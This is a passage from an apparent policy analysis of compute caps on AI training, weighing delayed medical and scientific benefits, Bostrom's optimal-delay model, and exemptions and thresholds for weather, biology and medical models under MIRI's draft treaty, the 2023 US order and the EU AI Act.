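But in the same essay he calls for slower progress. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. So he accepts some delay to the cures he hopes for. But in a follow-up quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits.

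Anthropic's first concrete step is to wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it to improve later ones, according to Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slower development. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and supporters of a cap is therefore about how long a delay is needed for safety.

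### Trials, laboratories and data

AlphaFold has changed laboratory work far more than medicine. Biologists can look up a predicted protein structure in minutes, while finding one by experiment might take months. But knowing the structure resolves only an early question in drug development. It doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient or whether a drug will be toxic. About nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, mostly because they do harm or don't work well enough.

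In *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI expects that AI will produce more and better drug candidates but that laboratory experiments and clinical trials will still take years. Any drug that regulators approve by 2030 was probably already in development when the report came out. Epoch therefore thinks AI's contributions are unlikely to lead to approved drugs by then under current rules.

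Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 3.5 years to find a candidate (Biohub's figure is three to four years). An AI that found candidates instantly would cut the total to 8.5 years. That is a useful gain, but far short of the tenfold speedup needed for a century of progress in a decade.

A cap can still harm patients when drug trials are slow. If better AI would have found a good drug two years sooner, the cap delays patients' access by two years, even if trials take another eight. The cap does much less harm if hospitals and laboratories are already testing as many candidates as they can, because extra candidates would have to wait.

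Amodei replies in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a lot of time to detect any effect. A drug with a dramatic effect gets through trials faster. On this view, a more capable AI would help mainly by raising the success rate of drug candidates. If two in ten succeeded instead of one, the same trials would yield twice as many medicines. Nobody has yet shown that a general model can raise the success rate this way.

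Bostrom, who generally favours building superintelligence soon, expects systems just short of AGI to have little immediate effect on death rates. New treatments would still have to pass trials and then reach patients around the world.

The bottlenecks are weaker in fields that need no physical experiments. Epoch expects software and mathematics to benefit most, and in 2025 it thought AI might solve the FrontierMath benchmark as early as 2027. GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the benchmark's hardest tier sooner than that. A cap of 10^24 would sacrifice more benefit in mathematics, where better general models have already brought progress, than in weather forecasting. Forecasters mostly need more data, including readings from new sensors, and sometimes permission to install them. In energy, Epoch thinks AI could help run power plants and industrial processes more efficiently, but it thinks the effect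 on emissions depends heavily on how society uses AI.

### Gains from assistants already in use

Randomised trials suggest that existing assistants bring moderate gains. Epoch's starting estimate is that they raise productivity in desk work by 10–20%, based on trials of programmers using GitHub Copilot, but it notes that some other studies found no gain or a loss. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an early assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support workers resolve roughly 15% more problems an hour, and that the least experienced workers gained most.

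Such gains may add up to little across a whole economy. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total US productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He counted only the tasks that companies could profitably hand to AI in that time, and left out new scientific discoveries. If he is right, Webb's claim of decades of growth from existing models looks very optimistic, and so does Aguirre's claim that people already have most of what they need.

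None of these studies compares an existing assistant with a much better one in the same job, so they can't show how much benefit a cap would prevent. Epoch expects later systems to have larger effects than Copilot did. But clinicians at Penda often ignored good advice from the model they already had, which suggests that a better model might not have a larger effect there.

Aguirre also wouldn't count all the forgone output as a loss. He cites economic modelling by Anton Korinek and others in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs, then collapse once it can replace whole workers. A cap that stopped AI before that point would give up some output to protect people's incomes.

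### Bostrom's estimate of the cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses this figure to argue that going without superintelligence is dangerous too. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, their risk of dying will stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them 1,400 more years on average.

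Given a choice between launching now and never launching, launching gives people more expected years as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

A cap is a delay, however, and safety research can continue in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the delay that gives people the most expected years is:

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of disaster if someone launched today, and r is how fast safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ (1/40) before launch and m₁ (1/1,400) afterwards. If p is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, r is 0.105, the expression in square brackets is 1.07, and the best delay is about eight months. If the expression is 1 or less, launching immediately is best under the formula.

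This result is very sensitive to the death rate. Bostrom's m₀ of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual figure is about 0.76%, or 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. Most people's chance of dying stays low for decades and then climbs steeply, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than a constant rate of 1/40 implies. The table applies the formula with his assumptions, then with the actual death rate, then with his death rate but a superintelligence that adds only 20 years of life. In all three cases, safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year.

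| Chance of disaster if launched now | Best delay, Bostrom's assumptions | Best delay, actual death rate | Best delay, only 20 extra years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 20 years | 20 years |

(The actual death rate would rise as today's population ages, so the longer delays in that column are somewhat too long.)

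On Bostrom's assumptions, each person loses about 97 expected years from a ten-year delay if the risk is 20%. If the model uses the actual death rate instead, each person gains roughly that many. Unless the risk is already low, the case against a decade-long cap depends heavily on the model's simplified death rate.

In Bostrom's variations, caring less about the distant future or being reluctant to gamble with one's life usually lengthens the best delay before launch. The best delay is shorter if life after launch would be much better, or if priority goes to people who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

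One of Bostrom's variations supports Aguirre's case. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it. So the more that tools can do for medicine, the less benefit people would lose under a cap on general systems.

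### Objections to counting life-years

Bostrom's measure is an average, so it doesn't account for how the gains are distributed. By this measure, a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity would count as worthwhile if the survivors lived 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years per person. Bostrom doesn't recommend this, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

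Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and he wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes that risk. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he omitted the perspective that includes future people and might never get to it. His 2003 work showed that, from that perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

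*why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that nobody can predict consequences over such timescales. Hardly anyone would accept a devastating war now because of a calculation about the next billion years. But this reply doesn't justify a hasty launch, because even Bostrom's assumptions, which count only people alive today, favour waiting nine years if the risk is 50%.

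Bostrom's stronger objection is that caps come at the wrong time. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and he would save the pause for that stage. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop developers well before then. MIRI answers that nobody knows where the danger starts, so developers who plan to stop at the last moment may stop too late.

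*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a similar trade-off without counting benefits. An extra month of research makes later development safer, but the developer remains exposed to the dangers of the systems it already has. Waiting is worthwhile if it removes more danger than those systems pose in the meantime. If computing power keeps growing during the wait, the developer may also move faster when it resumes, which could undo some of the safety gain.

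### How the level and length of a cap change the cost

For society as a whole, most benefits above a cap are only delayed. For a person who dies before a cure arrives, the loss is permanent. The number of such people depends on how long the cap delays new medicines and what share of deaths those medicines would have prevented:

lives lost = 62 million × years of delay × share of deaths prevented

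The table compares these deaths with the 8.2 billion lives that human extinction would end. Each cell shows how many percentage points a cap would have to take off the chance of extinction to save as many existing people as would die because of the cap. The shares are illustrative, since nobody knows the true share.

| Share of deaths prevented | Two-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
|---|---|---|
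| 1% | 1.2 million deaths, 0.015 points | 12 million deaths, 0.15 points |
| 10% | 12 million deaths, 0.15 points | 124 million deaths, 1.5 points |
| 100%, from the first day | 124 million deaths, 1.5 points | 1.24 billion deaths, 15 points |

The bottom row, the most extreme reading of the 170,000 deaths a day, assumes that without the cap, superintelligence would be ready when the cap takes effect, work safely, and end all deaths immediately. Given how long trials take, the upper rows are more realistic for the next decade or so. On these numbers, someone who thinks a two-year cap would lower the risk of extinction by even one percentage point should accept it, while a twenty-year cap is a closer call if better AI would have prevented a tenth of deaths.

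The choice between MIRI's cap of 10^24 and Aguirre's of 10^27 matters most if medical progress requires general models somewhat better than today's but well short of superintelligence. MIRI's cap would delay those models for as long as it lasted, whereas developers could probably build many of them under Aguirre's. If the big medical gains require superintelligence, both caps would delay them equally, provided both work as intended. If narrow tools and existing models are enough, neither cap would hold medicine back much.

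Aguirre's number is also less certain if the cap lasts a long time. If nobody lowered it, better methods might eventually produce Amodei's powerful AI below 10^27 FLOP, with both its benefits and its risks. If regulators lowered it as methods improved, the lost benefits would be much the same within a decade as under MIRI's cap.

Either cap could also stay in place after it is no longer needed. Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, because at any given time the people in charge may be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. Benefits that people had expected only to be delayed would then never arrive. The governing body in MIRI's draft could prevent this only if its members agreed on when it was safe to raise the thresholds.

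## Exemptions and separate thresholds for scientific models

Governments could exempt useful models from a cap or set separate thresholds for some fields. No known weather, materials or biology model comes near Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, so exemptions matter mainly for MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's draft allows exemptions but gives little detail about who would qualify. Two possible precedents are a US executive order that set a lower threshold for biology and a European Union test that leaves out large models that perform only one task.

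### The carve-outs in MIRI's draft

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets the training limits and would let the agreement's technical agency grant "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. The United States and China would jointly appoint the Director-General, and either could veto a carveout.

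An exemption could allow training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight. It could also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which otherwise need the inspectors' permission. Biologists might use the presumption more often, since all three versions of the protein model ESMC fall in that range.

The commentary on Article IV explains the thresholds in detail but doesn't discuss carve-outs, so it is unclear what counts as medical technology, what evidence an applicant would need, or how long a decision could take. The carve-out clause also doesn't mention the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. A group of hospitals that retrained an open model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would exceed that limit, and the draft doesn't say whether a medical carve-out would permit it.

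Nor does the clause lift the restriction to approved techniques, so an exempt medical model might have to use increasingly old methods.

The draft's permission for research on particular applications doesn't lift the training limits either. Climate scientists could freely study better ways to model clouds, but they would need an exemption to train a model using 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, training it without one would create a presumption that they were trying to build superintelligence, as would any unauthorised development that breaks the limits.

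MIRI's proposal would also let the agency test new models in secure conditions and use the results to update the thresholds, subject to the same veto. If large DNA models kept proving harmless, the agency could propose a higher threshold for them instead of considering exemptions one at a time.

### The lower US threshold for biology

The US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, but set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", meaning mostly DNA, RNA or protein sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* quotes the clause.

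Developers above either threshold had to report their plans, security measures and red-team test results, but they could still train their models. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote a permanent definition.

When Epoch AI examined the order, it named one biology model above the 10^23 FLOP threshold, the protein model xTrimoPGLM, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That estimate, based on 1 trillion training tokens, puts the model under MIRI's cap. More than a dozen other biology models were within a factor of ten of the order's threshold. Later models such as EDEN and the largest ESMC would have exceeded it, and Evo 2 would have done so 22-fold.

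The biology threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data, which left out models trained on a smaller share of it. Epoch AI gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta trained with more than 10^23 FLOP on data that included protein and DNA databases. The threshold probably didn't apply to Galactica because these databases made up a minority of its training data.

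A larger model could train on far more biological data and still fall outside a threshold for primarily biological models. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses about 10 trillion tokens. The roughly 7 billion known protein sequences, at 300 amino acids each, come to about 2 trillion tokens, so the model could train on all of them and they would make up only a fifth of its data.

A regulator could close the gap by counting only the compute spent on biological data:

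biological compute = total training compute × biological share of the training tokens

In this example, that is 10^25 × 0.2 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 20 times the threshold.

Alongside its compute thresholds, the order included measures that would apply however small the AI model was (Federal Register, 2023). It called for security reviews of government data that could help someone develop biological weapons. It also directed agencies that fund life-science research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a screening framework.

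### The European test of generality

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. In its guidelines, the European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The criteria include language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

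Evidence about the model's abilities can override this presumption. A model that meets both conditions isn't general-purpose if it does only a narrow set of tasks well, and one that doesn't meet them may still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The Commission's examples include several models trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is exactly MIRI's cap. The narrow models in the table fall outside the definition only if they perform no other tasks well.

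| Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Presumed general-purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Speech transcription | Yes | Outside, because it is narrow |
| Music with lyrics | Yes | Outside, because it is narrow |
| Image sharpening or repair | Yes | Outside, because it is narrow |
| Chess or video games | No | Outside |
| Weather or other physical systems | No | Outside |

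None of the examples is a biology model. A DNA model generates strings of letters but can't use them to converse or explain anything, so Evo 2 probably falls outside the definition. The Act's extra duties for systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, so a pure DNA model could exceed even the 10^25 threshold without being subject to them. The American order singled out biology models because of concerns about weapons, whereas the European definition is based on versatility and probably leaves them out.

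The Commission uses its test to decide which developers have extra duties, not who may train a model. If a government used the same test to grant exemptions from a ban, developers would have a much stronger reason to make general models look narrow.

### Five ways to define an exempt model

**Training data.** MIRI's draft would already give inspectors access to all the training data, so they could check whether most of it was biological. But a developer could get around a rule based on that majority by adding biological data to ordinary text. For example, it could use 10^25 FLOP to train a model on 5.1 trillion nucleotides and 4.9 trillion tokens of text. The model would count as mostly biological, although the text alone would account for 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost five times MIRI's cap.

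Counting compute by type of data would also fix this. Training on DNA would be exempt, while training on text would be capped at 10^24 FLOP. Regulators would still have to decide how to treat scientific papers, computer code and video.

**Possible outputs.** An inspector can quickly see whether a model produces temperatures on a map, nucleotides or words. But a test based on outputs can also cover specialised tools. Some versions of Cosmos, Nvidia's world model for robots and cars, make video from a text prompt, so the Commission would presume that they are general-purpose.

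The test can also miss a disguised language model. Three nucleotides have 64 possible combinations, more than enough for the alphabet, so a developer could train a DNA model on English text encoded as nucleotides. An inspector would also have to check the training data. Even then, the inspector could not identify misuse from the output format, because harmful and harmless genomes use the same four letters.

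An exemption can be based on a model's declared purpose, as in MIRI's draft, which names medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An inspector could check contracts and funding applications, and later look at who uses the model. But a declared purpose doesn't limit what the finished model can do. Penda turned GPT-4o into a clinical adviser using only written instructions, and OpenAI could have described the same model as medical before training it. Purposes can also change, especially after a developer lets anyone download the model.

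An inspector could test a model on tasks such as coding, general reasoning and long unsupervised work, and exempt it if it did badly. This comes closest to measuring what a cap is meant to limit. However, the test comes only after training, and MIRI adds that evaluators often fail to draw out everything a model can do.

Testing during training would partly address this. The draft lets the agency request copies of an unfinished model and pause a run if the test results are worrying. A developer could train up to 10^24 FLOP, submit a copy, and continue only if the model was still poor at everything outside its field. But such testing wouldn't prevent someone from adding general abilities by fine-tuning the finished model.

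A regulator could license training runs case by case, using all four of the other checks and attaching conditions about security or release. MIRI's approval procedure for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP resembles this. Case-by-case licensing is the most flexible approach and probably the best for unusual models, but it is slow and depends on the regulator's judgement.

Under MIRI's draft, an American or Chinese inspector could also refuse a run for reasons unrelated to the model. Companies with valuable data might be reluctant to apply. Basecamp, for example, would have to show inspectors the DNA collection its business depends on, although they would have only supervised access and would be forbidden to remove data. Universities, which according to Epoch AI build most publicly documented biology models, might struggle with the paperwork.

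### Four models under the rules

The weather model in the table is hypothetical, since the best-known weather models were trained with far less than 10^24 FLOP. The medical assistant is also hypothetical and uses a new base model as large as MedGemma 27B's. Aguirre's cap would allow all four systems.

| Model | MIRI's draft | US order of 2023 | European test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model, 2 × 10^24 FLOP | Needs a carve-out | No report | Outside |
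| Evo 2, 2.2 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out | **Report** | Probably outside |
| Intern-S1, 8.4 × 10^23 on top of its base model's 4.8 × 10^24 | **Over the limit for further training; carve-out unclear** | No report | **General-purpose** |
| Medical assistant, 2.3 × 10^24 | Needs a carve-out; may not qualify | No report | **General-purpose** |

The weather model would qualify for an exemption under any of the five definitions because it learns from atmospheric measurements, produces numbers on a grid and can't answer questions about anything else. MIRI's draft doesn't list weather forecasting among the carve-outs, but the Director-General could add it as a safe activity. An exemption should perhaps be narrower than the Commission's example, which covers "physical systems" in general and so could include models of explosions.

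Evo 2 is equally narrow, but that doesn't make it safe. Researchers have used it to design viruses that attack bacteria, and someone might try similar methods to design a virus that harms people. Its developers assessed the risks before release and left certain viral sequences out of the training data.

Whether Evo 2 would get an exemption depends on what "safe" means in MIRI's draft agreement. The agreement's main purpose is to prevent extinction from superintelligence, and a DNA model seems unlikely to lead to that. If "safe" refers only to that risk, the Director-General could readily exempt a successor to Evo 2. But Scher and colleagues also mention new biological weapons among the dangers of AI. If "safe" covers those as well, an exemption would need conditions on the model's training data and release.

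Intern-S1 is a general language model labeled as scientific. The scientific text in its further training makes up only about 6% of all the tokens it was trained on, including its base model's. It would pass a test based on declared purpose but probably fail those based on data, outputs and abilities.

European law could still leave its developers with few duties, because their further training used only about 17% as much compute as the base model's training. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties when that share reaches one-third. MIRI's draft would forbid the same training run.

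The medical assistant is the hardest case because MIRI's draft names medical technology but doesn't define it. Fine-tuning an existing base model for medicine usually takes less than 10^23 FLOP, so it needs no exemption. A developer would need an exemption to train a new base model above the cap, but at that stage the model can't be distinguished from the base model of any other assistant.

If the medical carve-out covered general-purpose base models, a company could train one above the cap, sell it to a hospital and then use it for everything else. MIRI's summary of the draft mentions "narrow" medical purposes, a restriction that would prevent this. But narrow medical models such as image readers are already below the cap, so the carve-out would mostly speed up their approval.

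A more useful exemption would raise the 10^23 limit for retraining existing base models on medical data. Hospitals could then get better assistants without anyone training a new general model above the cap, though inspectors would have to check that the extra training was medical.

### Why biology pulls both ways

Biologists have a strong case for an exemption, because Evo 2 and EDEN are the clearest examples of scientific models above MIRI's cap. But there is also a strong case for stricter rules on biology models, because a model that predicts which mutations a virus can tolerate could help researchers design a vaccine that keeps working as the virus changes, or help someone make a virus that evades vaccines.

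A stricter threshold would affect medicine too. If a government banned training above the American reporting threshold of 10^23 operations, nobody could train another model as large as the biggest ESMC model, which Biohub's successful protein designs depended on.

Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including general language models that people use for biology. Only 3.2% had documented safeguards against misuse, such as filtering dangerous outputs or restricting access.

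| Group | With documented safeguards |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All other models | **1.4%** |

Epoch doesn't give the underlying counts, but the percentages are consistent with 21 of 22 frontier language models and 17 of the other 1,174 models. Only 2.5% of all the models had a documented risk assessment, and 2.3% had a test for dangerous abilities. Companies that make general assistants now routinely do such checks, but most developers of specialised biology models don't report any.

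The survey doesn't show that the other models are dangerous. Many do harmless jobs and may need no safeguards. The figures also depend on what developers wrote down and what Epoch's software found in their papers. Staff removed false reports by checking every safeguard the software reported, but they could have missed safeguards it didn't find.

Epoch didn't test the existing safeguards, so they may not work either. About a third of the specialised models with safeguards were trained on filtered data, as Evo 2 was. If anyone can download such a model, a user can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning it on the excluded data. This could take as little compute as the phage designers used to fine-tune Evo 2, and no proposed compute limit would stop a run that small.

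### Why compute is a poor measure of biological risk

Compute isn't the main limit on biology models, and Epoch AI thinks it may matter even less for misuse. For example, the version of ESM-2 that best predicts the effects of mutations has only 650 million parameters. Reaching the American threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have required training it on about 25 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as all known protein sequences provide.

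Compute is also harder to estimate in biology than in language modelling, because developers use many different designs. And a threshold goes out of date as models grow. If compute for leading sequence models keeps growing at the 3.7-fold a year estimated earlier, a leading model at 10^22 FLOP would be followed by one at 10^23 in less than two years.

A reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP could still help a government decide which biology models to examine first, because few have reached it so far. But the government shouldn't assume that models below the threshold are safe, and banning every model above it would probably stop more useful research than misuse.

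### Controlling data, access and synthesis

Several current proposals don't depend on a model's training compute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting biological data into security levels and keeping the more hazardous kinds in "trusted research environments", where researchers train models on isolated computers and staff check the results before anything leaves.

Such environments already exist for other sensitive data, but not for large AI training runs, which might need special computing clusters or help from cloud companies. Governments also can't recall sequences that are already public, so the approach would mainly protect new data, such as measurements of how particular mutations change a virus.

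Software can also check what users ask a biology model to design. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that follows recommendations from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The program screens each design, attaches a signed record of the result, and sets each user's access based on the risk and whether they have a verified legitimate purpose.

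In a test on 844 records, one of the program's classifiers missed 28% of the dangerous cases and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. The whole system refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but these came from only three templates, so it might refuse some real research, which is more varied.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also proposes duties for cloud companies, which would verify customers and watch for misuse, and for funders, which would require a safety review before supporting a project. Cloud companies now check customers inconsistently, and funders struggle to separate dangerous work from medical work because the two overlap.

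Laboratory rules apply even when nobody can control the model. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) describes China's Biosecurity Law of 2021, which requires biotechnology projects to be classified by risk and bars individuals from owning controlled equipment. Fines can reach 10 million yuan. Screening DNA orders also works at the laboratory stage, since a person with a dangerous design still has to make it.

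International enforcement is weaker because the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying that countries comply. The inspectors MIRI proposes could require data controls and restricted access as conditions for exempting a new DNA model, but they couldn't impose those conditions on Evo 2, because people can already run their own copies.
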